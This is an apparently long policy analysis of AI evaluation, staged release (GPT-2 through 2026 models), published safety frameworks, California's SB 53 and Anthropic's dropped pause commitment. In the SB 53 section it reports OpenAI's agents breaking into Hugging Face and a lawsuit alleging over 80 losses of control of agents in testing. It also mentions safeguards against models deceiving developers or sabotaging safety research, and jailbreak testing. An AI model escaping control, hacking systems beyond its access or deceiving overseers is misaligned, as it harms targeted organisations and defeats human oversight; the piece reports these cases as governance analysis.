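Admitting outside evaluators takes some staff time and means giving up some secrecy, and the company gets much of the reputational benefit as soon as it announces the arrangement. Acting on a finding can be much more disruptive, because it can mean retraining a model, blocking paying customers or delaying a launch. A company may therefore sincerely want outside evaluation and still avoid acting on the results.

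This is one reason some critics distrust the whole arrangement. *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad* argues that evaluation, a favourite project of people worried about extinction from AI, has ended up helping the companies. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) makes the more moderate point that evaluators can be formally independent yet work largely on developers' terms. Both concerns are fair, but the weaknesses METR found at Anthropic would probably have stayed hidden longer if the company had denied it access.

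Wider access won't close the gap by itself. The Belfer Center researchers compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and concluded that AI needs formal procedures for responding to findings, fixing faults and checking the fixes. Charnock and Williams's group propose a version of these procedures that companies could adopt voluntarily. A named senior employee would be responsible for the response, serious unresolved concerns would go to the board, and the company would publish which recommendations it accepted and report its progress.

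Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, it retrained the model to be as dangerous as possible to estimate what a malicious user could achieve. Outside assessors reviewed the method over several weeks and recommended changes. OpenAI adopted some of them, recorded which ones, and gave its reasons for rejecting the others. If companies did this for every serious finding, researchers could tell whether a company had quietly fixed a problem or left it unfixed. But the gpt-oss recommendations concerned how OpenAI ran a test. A company would find it harder to publish such a record after rejecting a recommendation to delay a launch.

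## Staged release, from GPT-2 to Claude Mythos

Red-teamers usually get a few weeks with a model, while its users have months and try things that no tester thought of. Staged release lets developers treat some of that use as a longer test. OpenAI tried it in 2019 with its language model GPT-2. For several years after that, developers mostly released their best models to everyone at once, but in 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all went back to giving selected users more access than the public.

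### GPT-2 in four steps

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. It had trained the model to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages, and the model could continue a prompt for several coherent paragraphs. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it would not publish the full model because people could use it to write misleading news, impersonate others online and automate spam. It published a much smaller version and called the decision an experiment.

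At that point OpenAI had no schedule for releasing the rest and promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. It began using the term "staged release" in May, when it published a larger version. MIT Technology Review described this as a revision of OpenAI's earlier stance. The versions released at each stage differed in their number of parameters, or weights.

| 2019 | Parameters | Share of full size | Credibility of its text (out of 10) |
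|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | – |
| May | 355 million | 23% | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 50% | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 100% | 6.91 |

The credibility scores come from a survey by researchers at Cornell University, one of four institutions that studied the larger versions before the public could use them. Doubling the model's size in the last step raised the score by only 0.19 points, and OpenAI gave this as a reason to release the largest version.

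Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for causes such as white supremacy and jihadism. OpenAI built a detector that caught about 95 per cent of the full model's output, but the company had already estimated that a working system would need at least 99.9 per cent accuracy. If a model wrote 1 per cent of 10,000 posts on a website, a detector that was right 95 per cent of the time about both human and machine text would flag 95 posts by the model and 495 by people. About five in six flags would be false. At 99.9 per cent accuracy, about one in eleven would be.

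OpenAI also watched forums where people organise disinformation and harassment. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, reported that some users discussed misusing GPT-2, but none seemed to have the skill or a serious plan to do so. Nothing OpenAI learned stopped any stage of the release. In August it said a partner's findings might change its plan to release the full model within a few months, and in November it released the model.

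By then, withholding the model offered little protection. More than five groups had told OpenAI that they had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a version over five times as large. Other developers had published larger language models since August. OpenAI kept to its plan anyway, to give the field a test case of a complete staged release.

### Was the danger exaggerated?

Many researchers objected from the start to OpenAI's decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model. Howard (2019) reported in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* that academics who worked on language mostly reacted badly, and that some saw no reason for the secrecy except to attract press coverage. François Chollet, creator of a popular AI programming library, called the decision a publicity stunt, according to VentureBeat. Anima Anandkumar of Nvidia argued that it would hurt students and academics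 with few resources while doing little to stop malicious people from copying the model.

The digital rights group EFF objected that OpenAI had let journalists try the full model before researchers could, and had published a list of dangers without seriously assessing them. It also rejected OpenAI's comparison with "responsible disclosure", in which someone who finds a software flaw keeps it secret until the maker fixes it. Nobody could fix the world's vulnerability to fake news, so there was no obvious point at which to release the full model.

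OpenAI's researchers replied that they were not confident the model would do more good than harm. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended them, arguing that AI research had to consider misuse to be sustainable.

The critics were right that the February announcement gave no estimate of how likely any misuse was. The later monitoring also suggests that unskilled troublemakers were a smaller threat than OpenAI had feared, but it is weak evidence about governments and organised criminals, whom OpenAI admitted it could not observe well. Solaiman and colleagues thought that press coverage of the launch had prompted much of the talk of misuse, so the warning may have attracted some of the people OpenAI was worried about.

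Still, OpenAI gave up little by experimenting with staged release. It was a non-profit giving its model away, so the nine-month delay lost it some goodwill among researchers but no sales. Several other developers, including the Allen Institute for AI and Hugging Face, soon held back their own larger models.

### Selling access and publishing weights

OpenAI did not publish the weights of its next model, GPT-3, in 2020. Customers sent prompts to OpenAI's servers and paid according to how much text the model processed. A company that sells a model this way can refuse certain requests, close an abuser's account or withdraw the model. It also has to control access in order to charge for it, so withholding the weights, a precaution that had annoyed researchers in 2019, became part of OpenAI's business.

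Making customers wait had no such advantage. OpenAI dropped GPT-3's waiting list in November 2021, and a year later it opened ChatGPT to anyone from the first day. Relative advantage explains this quite well. Companies kept staged release's control over the model, which earned money, and mostly gave up its waiting periods, which delayed income.

Control of this kind also makes staging far easier to try. GPT-2 was a poor trial in Rogers's sense because anyone could download each released version, and OpenAI could not take it back, only withhold the next larger one. A developer that publishes weights can stage access only before publication, which is why OpenAI tested gpt-oss in its most dangerous form before release.

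Even the earlier stages can easily fail if many people have the weights. In 2022 Stability AI let the public use its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on a hosted service before publishing the weights. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), the weights leaked 12 days later.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In early April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it would not sell to the public. The model's skill with software made it very good at finding security flaws, and it had already found thousands of previously unknown ones. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. It wanted them all to find and fix flaws in their own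 software before attackers had a comparable model.

Partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws within about two months. On 2 June, in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the project, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It also wrote that a general release would need very strong safeguards, and that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had built them yet.

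A week later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone, and described its safeguards as now strong enough. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) highlighted how quickly the company had moved from a handful of users to a public version. Such safeguards take more than a week to build, so either they were almost ready on 2 June or Anthropic had changed its mind about how strong they needed to be.

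If Fable 5's filters flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older and weaker model answered it instead. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. Outsiders had spent over 1,000 hours in a bug bounty without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of blocked requests. But UK AISI had made progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic gave its existing partners Mythos 5, the same model without the cyber safeguards.

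On 12 June the US government barred foreign nationals from both models, including those who worked for Anthropic. To comply, Anthropic switched the models off for everyone. It argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that officials seemed to be reacting to a narrow jailbreak, which had revealed minor flaws that other public models could find without any jailbreak.

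The government also lifted the ban in stages. On 26 June it let a small group of security teams and infrastructure providers use Mythos 5 again, while Fable 5 remained unavailable (Fortune, 2026). Four days later it lifted the remaining controls, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. The interruption shows how completely a company can reverse the release of a model that runs on its own servers, but it is not evidence that Anthropic would withdraw a model voluntarily, because the government imposed it.

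By November the arrangement had settled into two tiers. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announces another model split this way, with Fable 5.2 open to everyone and Mythos 5.2 limited to approved organisations doing security or biomedical work. Anthropic keeps records of Mythos users' activity for 30 days by default to check for misuse. GPT-2's staged release ended with everyone having the full model, but Anthropic has little reason ever to give the public Mythos without safeguards, although it still hopes to reduce false alarms.

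### Security programmes at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI had started vetting security users two months before Anthropic's announcement, when it published *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) on 5 February alongside the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. In April it added levels of verification, and users at the highest level could apply for GPT-5.4-Cyber, which refuses fewer security requests. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted this with Anthropic's short list of partners. Anthropic chose organisations whose failure could harm millions of people, while OpenAI tried to reach many defenders and relied on identity checks.

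The two approaches have since converged. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that GPT-6 Astra blocked tasks such as writing working attacks at launch, and that trusted users would get wider abilities later. The programme for trusted users, now called Daybreak, still has levels. OpenAI relaxes its older models' refusals for users with ordinary approval, but users need a higher level of approval before it does the same for GPT-6.2 Astra, and an additional, separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber.

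Google's restriction was the shortest. On 28 October it released Gemini 4 Carbon only to security teams in its Fairwind Program. According to *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot* (Franzen, 2026), Google wanted to collect feedback and improve the model's guardrails, and promised a wide release "as soon as possible". Google opened the model to developers, businesses and consumers 13 days later (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*).

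Thirteen days gives a company time to fix a guardrail that keeps failing, but defenders can hardly repair much software in that time. The conditions for taking part do look serious. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* requires background checks on organisations, forbids them to share or resell access, and makes them track which employees use it.

### Why staging came back

Danger is the most obvious explanation. OpenAI could only speculate about how people might misuse GPT-2, whereas Mythos Preview's partners could count the flaws it found. EFF's objection to the earlier comparison with software disclosure is also much weaker here, because these flaws are in software and a few months' delay gives its makers time to repair them.

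But a company can have other reasons to stage a release, and four of them are hard to tell apart from outside:

| Possible reason | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Danger the company can demonstrate | Anthropic restricts the cyber and biology abilities of a model it otherwise sells to everyone | Anthropic's view of its safeguards changed within a week |
| Selected customers pay | Mythos Preview cost more than twice as much as Fable 5 | Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use, and Mythos 5.2 costs the same as Fable 5.2 |
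| Too little computing capacity | Anthropic limited Fable 5 on subscription plans because it expected very high demand | A shortage gives no reason to check what customers do |
| Government pressure | The US banned two Anthropic models and asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 | OpenAI and Anthropic started their programmes before the June ban |

Higher prices per word don't explain selected access well, but companies can profit from it in other ways. Google launched Fairwind for Google Cloud customers, government agencies and security partners, all of whom might spend more with Google later. Calling a model "too powerful to release" is also good advertising, as Chollet pointed out in 2019. But Anthropic went two months without selling its best model to most of its customers, which is evidence against a profit motive.

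A company that can't serve everyone loses less by choosing whom to serve, so a shortage of computers could make caution easier without being the reason for it. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it separated safety from capacity fairly clearly. It used filters to limit risky requests. To handle the expected shortage, it included the model in subscriptions for two weeks, after which subscribers would have to pay extra until capacity improved.

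Government pressure probably matters more now than it did in the spring. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported the request to OpenAI about GPT-5.6. Google had seen Anthropic lose two products overnight, so it had a good reason to start with approved users in October even if nobody asked it to. A company that stages its releases to avoid a ban may stop doing so once the threat has passed.

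Internal records could settle much of this. Access should have widened soon after safeguards passed a test if danger was decisive, or soon after new servers came online if capacity was. Lists of accepted and rejected applicants would show whether a small water company with good security had the same chance as a large bank that buys a lot of computing. It would also help to see how a company releases a model that is just as expensive to run but no better at hacking. The best evidence about government pressure would come from comparing the dates of officials' requests with the dates of companies' decisions.

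On the public evidence, danger best explains which abilities companies restrict, while money, capacity and politics probably influenced the timing and the choice of partners. Staging became attractive again once a company could withhold the most dangerous abilities and sell the rest, which fits Rogers's concept of relative advantage. Its trialability also helped, but the same flexibility makes staging easy to cut back, because a company that can open a programme in a day can also shorten the next one to a fortnight. We can't tell from these releases what a company would do if it were losing customers to a rival while it waited.

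### Who gets in, and for how long it matters

Choosing who may use the strongest models gives a company considerable power. Anthropic's launch partners included some of the richest companies in the world, and for two months they had a tool that their smaller competitors could not buy. By June, Anthropic had given about 200 organisations access, but it estimated that hundreds of thousands would eventually need the best available cyber tools. One safety argument for starting with large suppliers is that repairing one widely used program protects everyone who runs it, but this argument is weaker for a bank that mainly repairs its own systems.

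In 2019 Solaiman and colleagues warned that private sharing could disadvantage researchers without much computing power and create commercial conflicts of interest. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral "staged release board" should choose who gets early access. Outsiders would then have less reason to fear losing access if they published embarrassing results. A board would also make it harder for a company to favour its best customers, although someone would have to choose the board's members. Anthropic and Google still largely decide for themselves who can use their programmes.

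The other objection is that a restriction protects people only while nobody else offers the same abilities. In June, Anthropic expected many rivals to have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. It also said that models could now find flaws so quickly that checking and repairing them had become the slow part of security work.

Suppose defenders know of 10,000 flaws and can repair 500 a week. They need 20 weeks to repair them all, so a six-month lead is enough. If a rival releases an equally capable model after nine weeks, 5,500 flaws remain for attackers to find, however carefully the original developer vets its own users. If the rival publishes the weights, it can't undo the release by closing accounts or switching the model off.

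Cheaper models also catch up with restricted ones. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Claude Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, scored 67.6 per cent on a test of cyber scenarios. Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had released just weeks earlier to vetted users only, scored 61.7 per cent. Security teams now also have to apply for the advanced cyber abilities of Opus 5.5 and the smaller Sonnet 5.5. As these abilities reach ordinary models, Anthropic has to vet more people to maintain the same restriction, and defenders get a shorter head start.

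## Published safety frameworks, from company policy to law

In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google mostly decided how widely to release their strongest models after seeing what the models could do, although safety frameworks are meant to settle such questions in advance. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023. Less than three years later, both California and the European Union required the largest developers to have one.

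### How frameworks spread

METR had proposed the idea earlier in 2023. Eleven companies have since followed Anthropic, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research centre GovAI.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes its Responsible Scaling Policy |
| December 2023 | OpenAI publishes its Preparedness Framework |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes its Frontier Safety Framework. Days later, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promise to publish frameworks before the next summit, in Paris |
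| Summer 2024 | Magic, an American coding start-up, and Naver, a South Korean internet company, publish theirs |
| February 2025 | Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere and G42 publish theirs around the time of the Paris summit, and xAI publishes a draft |
| August 2025 | xAI publishes a fuller version |
| December 2025 | METR lists twelve frameworks, including one from Nvidia |
| January 2026 | California's law takes effect |

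When the sixteen companies made their promise in Seoul, only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had detailed policies, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). By the deadline, nine of the sixteen had one. xAI had only its draft, which was mostly placeholders. IBM summarised its existing practices, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. In late 2025, METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, still listed no policy from Mistral, Inflection, Zhipu (now Z.ai) or Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute. Of the four companies that joined the Seoul commitments later, Magic, Nvidia, 01.AI and Minimax, only the first two had published frameworks.

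### Imitation, a deadline and the prospect of law

Companies may have published safety frameworks because they were copying Anthropic, hurrying to meet a public deadline, or preparing for laws they expected. The dates help separate these causes, but not completely.

Copying best explains what the frameworks contain. Williams and Freund write that many companies modelled theirs on Anthropic's, and OpenAI still credited METR's original proposal in a framework it published in 2026. But copying is a weaker explanation for when companies published them. Only two companies followed Anthropic in the eight months before the Seoul summit, and most of the others waited until the last two weeks before the deadline. Without the deadline, some of them might have taken years or never finished.

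The deadline carried no penalty, and seven of the sixteen companies missed it or met it only in part. It seems to have influenced companies that cared what governments and other companies thought of them. It could get them to publish something, but it did little to improve the quality of what they published, as xAI's placeholders showed.

Expected regulation is the hardest cause to isolate. California was debating a stricter bill in the summer of 2024, and by that December a draft of the EU's code called for safety frameworks. A company writing its framework in January 2025 could have had both the summit and the regulators in mind. Magic is a partial exception, since it published its framework early and was far too small to be covered by the law California eventually passed.

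Regulation probably did more to shape later versions. The Future of Life Institute observed in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached. But the companies' models also became more dangerous over that period, which would be a good reason to expand the frameworks even without a law.

Companies can copy each other in weakening a safety practice as well as in adopting it. Williams and Freund worry that Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its pause commitment will give other companies an excuse to loosen their own.

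### What the twelve frameworks share

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), the December edition of its comparison, looks for nine elements in the twelve frameworks.

| Element | Frameworks that include it |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on released models | 12 |
| Some form of internal or outside oversight | 12 |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 |
| Protection of model weights | 11 |
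| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| A timetable for evaluations | 9 |
| Conditions for halting a release | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests that draw out a model's full ability | 7 |

All twelve companies promised safeguards and oversight, which they can provide in many ways, and all kept the right to revise their policies. Fewer promised things that could clearly stop them, such as a threshold or a condition for halting. Still, eight or nine promised to halt in some circumstances, perhaps because such a promise does not restrict a company until a model meets the condition.

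METR's counts show whether a framework includes an element but not how strong that element is. xAI's framework, for example, outlines thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize". Cohere's mainly covers harms such as malware and discriminatory outputs, not catastrophes.

The thresholds also vary a lot. In the version of Anthropic's framework that METR compared, one threshold covered a model that could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree to make and use a biological or chemical weapon. Meta asked whether its model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack. If a rival's model already offered the same help, Meta could argue that its own was not unique, and the rival could later cite Meta's model to make the same argument.

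### Marking the frameworks

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the same twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. The criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, cover how a company finds, analyses and reduces risks and decides who is responsible. For each criterion, they explained each company's score and suggested an improvement.

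The median framework scored 18 per cent. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere's lowest, at 8 per cent. A full score would require the thoroughness that people expect of a nuclear operator. The researchers based their scale on an earlier proposal whose lead author also worked on this study, and someone with a different view of good risk management might have produced quite different totals.

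Their comparison of companies with each other is more useful. A company that matched the best score on every criterion would get 54 per cent, three times the median. Some of that gap means little, because inconsistent marking alone would put the best of twelve scores above the median. But the gap is widest for governance, where a company matching the best scores would get 75 per cent and the median company got 20. Other industries have had audits and risk officers for decades, so AI companies can adopt them without new science. Yet seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero.

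All twelve scored below 25 per cent for defining how much risk they would accept. A framework could say that a release must not raise the yearly chance of an attack that kills a thousand people by more than one in 100,000. Most companies instead use words such as "severe" and "acceptable". A company with no stated limit can look at its test results first and then decide that the remaining risk is acceptable. The lack of limits is partly excusable because the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) found no clear method for setting them.

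Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments without clear justification. Most companies kept wide discretion over serious steps such as pausing, and did not say who would make the final decision. The researchers scored the companies' written frameworks, so the scores can't show which companies follow them.

In 2026, the Future of Life Institute similarly concluded that even the fuller frameworks had "weak teeth". Some still lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or clear decision-making authority. The institute grades companies on much more than their frameworks, so its grades don't show whether the 18 per cent median has risen.

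### How the frameworks became law

In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's first attempt at a law, SB 1047, and convened experts to suggest an alternative. SB 53, which he signed in September 2025, was "much narrower than its predecessor", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). Legislators had also cut its maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

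Under SB 53, a large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. Because the developer must comply with its framework, the promises in it become legal duties. The law lists the subjects a framework must cover but lets the company choose the thresholds and safeguards. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes the result as a "coevolution" between governments and companies.

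Anthropic supported SB 53, arguing that making its existing practices compulsory would stop rivals from dropping their own to gain an edge (Ticong, *Anthropic Backs SB 53*). The two rivals in the invented example needed a binding rule for the same reason.

New York followed with the RAISE Act in December 2025. The EU's AI Act imposes duties on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, and a voluntary Code of Practice gives them a recognised way to show that they comply.

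| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | Code of Practice (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What companies produce | A public framework, and a public safety report for each new frontier model | A public framework | A framework for the EU's AI Office, a public summary where necessary, and a report on each model |
| Who must have a framework | Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue and a model that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train | Large developers, defined much as in California | Signatories whose models pose "systemic risk" |
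| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations | Under the AI Act, €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |

California's law covers few companies, between five and eight according to the think tank Brookings. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) pointed out in October that the law missed the latest models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek because they took less computing power to train than the law's threshold. US government tests had found those models far easier to hijack than American ones. From 2027, a state department must review each year whether the threshold still makes sense.

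Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the EU code in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the AI Act. A company that refuses must still obey the Act and show by other means that it does.

Mistral ignored the Seoul deadline, but because it signed the code, it must give the AI Office a framework for any model with systemic risk, though outsiders may see only a summary. This suggests that law can get frameworks from companies that did not respond to a public deadline.

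The penalties differ far more than the duties. For a company with $20 billion in yearly sales, a 3 per cent fine is $600 million. A $1 million fine under SB 53 would not have changed the decision in the invented example, where a two-week delay cost the company $60 million. If SB 53 changes what companies do, it will probably be because breaking the law embarrasses them or helps someone else to sue.

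### California's first year

SB 53 is based on an approach in which companies design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence for them, and public bodies check their claims. The title of the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) sums up this approach. The November report calls the law a critical first step, partly because it should produce evidence for later policy. But some of the choices the report discusses are very basic, including how detailed a framework should be and how officials should sort incident reports.

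Verification is the weaker part of SB 53 so far. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), Americans for Responsible Innovation complained that the law had no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement would depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The best-known accusations in 2026 came from a small non-profit called the Midas Project.

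The first concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI released in February and classed as high-risk for cyberattacks. Its framework required extra safeguards to stop such models from deceiving their developers or sabotaging safety research, and the Midas Project said OpenAI had not put these in place. OpenAI told Fortune that the group had misread the framework, but admitted that the wording was "ambiguous". It said it had meant the safeguards only for models that could also work alone for long periods.

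Gallagher adds in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the Midas Project, that OpenAI admitted it had no robust way to measure that ability. This weakens OpenAI's defence, since the safeguards would then depend on a condition it could not reliably check. The dispute also shows a flaw in the law, which lets a company write an unclear rule and later choose the reading that suits it, unless a court disagrees.

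Gallagher makes a similar complaint about Google, which promises in its framework to run new evaluations after a "material increase in performance". In February Google updated its Deep Think mode, which then scored 84.6 per cent on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1. Google first said that its evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro still applied, then that it had done additional ones. A week after the update, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a separate model card, and Gallagher suspects that the new Deep Think had been running on that model all along. If so, people used the model for a week before Google published the evaluations.

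The third accusation concerns OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI wrote specifically for regulators and published in May 2026. It describes risk tiers from one to three. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI had not published a tier for any of its three major releases since publishing the framework, including GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI said it was confident that it complied with the law and pointed to the evaluations in its system cards.

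For cyberattacks, the omission may be mostly a labelling problem. The top cyber threshold in OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework closely resembles tier three, and OpenAI announced that Astra had crossed it. The omission is more serious for loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct or shut down a model, because the older framework has no such category. OpenAI does have some defence, because its legal framework commits it to using tiers only "where appropriate and practicable", describes most of the loss-of-control tiers as "exploratory", and sets none for manipulation.

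The law also did not cover the year's most famous loss of control. Companies must report serious incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the state said the incident did not meet the reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, said choosing the narrower one was a mistake. By late August, OpenAI was asking California for rules that went beyond reporting, according to Fortune.

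California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation and served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued in November. The department's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* invokes older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. It alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards, and states that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

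No court has tested these claims yet. If the state wins, a safety promise could cost an AI company far more than SB 53's $1 million penalty. Companies might then keep their promises more carefully or make fewer of them.

### One policy for regulators and another for everyone else

Just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document. Gallagher describes the compliance framework as much thinner, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. Anthropic's detailed promises were therefore in the voluntary policy, which the law does not enforce. Two months later, the company withdrew its promise to pause without having to change the compliance framework.

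This is good evidence that even a company that supports regulation will promise less when a regulator can enforce its promises. It is weaker evidence that the law deprived the public of a pause commitment. SB 53 allows a company to change its framework if it publishes the new version and explains why, and Anthropic did explain its change at length. It could probably have made the same change legally even if the Responsible Scaling Policy had been its only framework. Anthropic also says that much of the compliance framework reflects practices it has followed for years.

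Anthropic's legal document is stronger than its voluntary policy in one respect, the range of dangers it covers. Williams and Freund report that the February 2026 version of the Responsible Scaling Policy no longer covers radiological and nuclear weapons and no longer mentions cyber operations. The compliance framework covers all of these. OpenAI's legal framework likewise includes manipulation and loss of control, which are not categories in its Preparedness Framework. The law seems to have widened the range of dangers companies must consider, while giving them a reason to promise less about each.

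Companies were making vague promises before the laws, though. The frameworks that Stelling and colleagues graded were already full of discretionary language, and most companies had written them when nobody could fine them for a breach. One clear advantage of requiring publication is that a company can no longer take its framework down or quietly revise it. But Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) is still right that the public mostly gets "disclosure of intent".

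Many critics want outside auditors to check that companies follow their frameworks. Gallagher argues that this would not be enough, since an auditor would probably find that Anthropic complies with a framework the company designed to be easy to follow. She would prefer a system like the one in accounting, where an independent board writes the standards and a federal regulator oversees the board. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who has since joined OpenAI, has argued that AI changes too fast for legislators to define the best standards, and that SB 53's flexibility may be a strength. Gallagher also wants technical experts, not legislators, to write the details, but she objects to letting each company write its own. California could make some progress without a new board by deciding how much detail a framework must contain to satisfy the law.

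## Anthropic's promise to pause, and its withdrawal

Eight of the twelve safety frameworks that METR compared in December 2025 contained conditions for halting development. Anthropic's pause commitment was the oldest and best known of these, and the company withdrew it two months later. The employee who led the change publicly defended it at length, and critics answered him in detail, so outsiders know more about why this commitment ended than they do about almost any other abandoned safety practice.

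### The promise of 2023

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 19 September 2023. In it, Anthropic sorted models into AI safety levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous germs. Each higher level required stronger security and protection against misuse. Anthropic said it would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its models improved faster than its safeguards.

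The policy included a margin for error. Anthropic would test a model each time its effective compute, a measure of computing power that also counts improvements in training methods, had grown fourfold. It designed the tests to give a warning at about a sixth of the effective compute at which the model would become dangerous. A model just below the warning level at one test could therefore reach at most about two-thirds of the dangerous amount by the next. That test would then give the warning, and Anthropic would stop training until the safeguards were ready.

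Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. Customers would keep access to existing models during the pause. If a model overshot the next level during training, staff would lock down its weights and executives would decide whether to delete them.

The promise had a narrow exception. Anthropic could imagine loosening its rules in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, if AI could also help prevent the catastrophe. The company would first consult governments and, as far as possible, make its case in public. In a footnote, Anthropic ruled out ordinary competition as a justification, saying that a dangerous model would not become acceptable because other companies had dangerous models too.

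But the board could amend any of this after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body Anthropic had set up. The company only had to publish the change before it took effect.

### A broader clause and a near miss

A year later, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) added a much broader competitor clause, also in a footnote, that no longer required a rogue state or an imminent catastrophe. It applied if any other developer passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that seriously endangered the world. Anthropic could then lower its own safeguards, because its models would add little to the existing risk. If it did, it would have to acknowledge the overall danger and put significant effort into persuading the American government to regulate.

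Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described itself on its opening page as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The main text still required Anthropic to pause training if its security fell behind, and to delete a model's weights if no other measure was enough. Footnote 18 made the promise conditional, but someone who read only the opening page would have thought it was firm.

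The promise came closest to delaying a model in May 2025, when Anthropic could no longer rule out that its newest model would help novices make biological weapons. Its stricter safeguards were ready in time, so it did not need to pause. But that month it also relaxed its security standard, which no longer required it to stop sophisticated insiders, such as skilled employees with access to the model's weights, from stealing them. Anthropic called this a minor revision. It argued that the main danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak was more likely than a theft to cause this. The argument is plausible, but because Anthropic relaxed the standard in the month it had to meet it, outsiders cannot be sure whether the original would have delayed the model.

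### What changed in version 3.0

The third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

| Subject | Previous policy | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Anthropic pauses if its own safeguards aren't ready | No general promise, but Anthropic will delay in two situations that depend on rivals |
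| Existing protection against chemical and biological misuse | Required | Still required, whatever rivals do |
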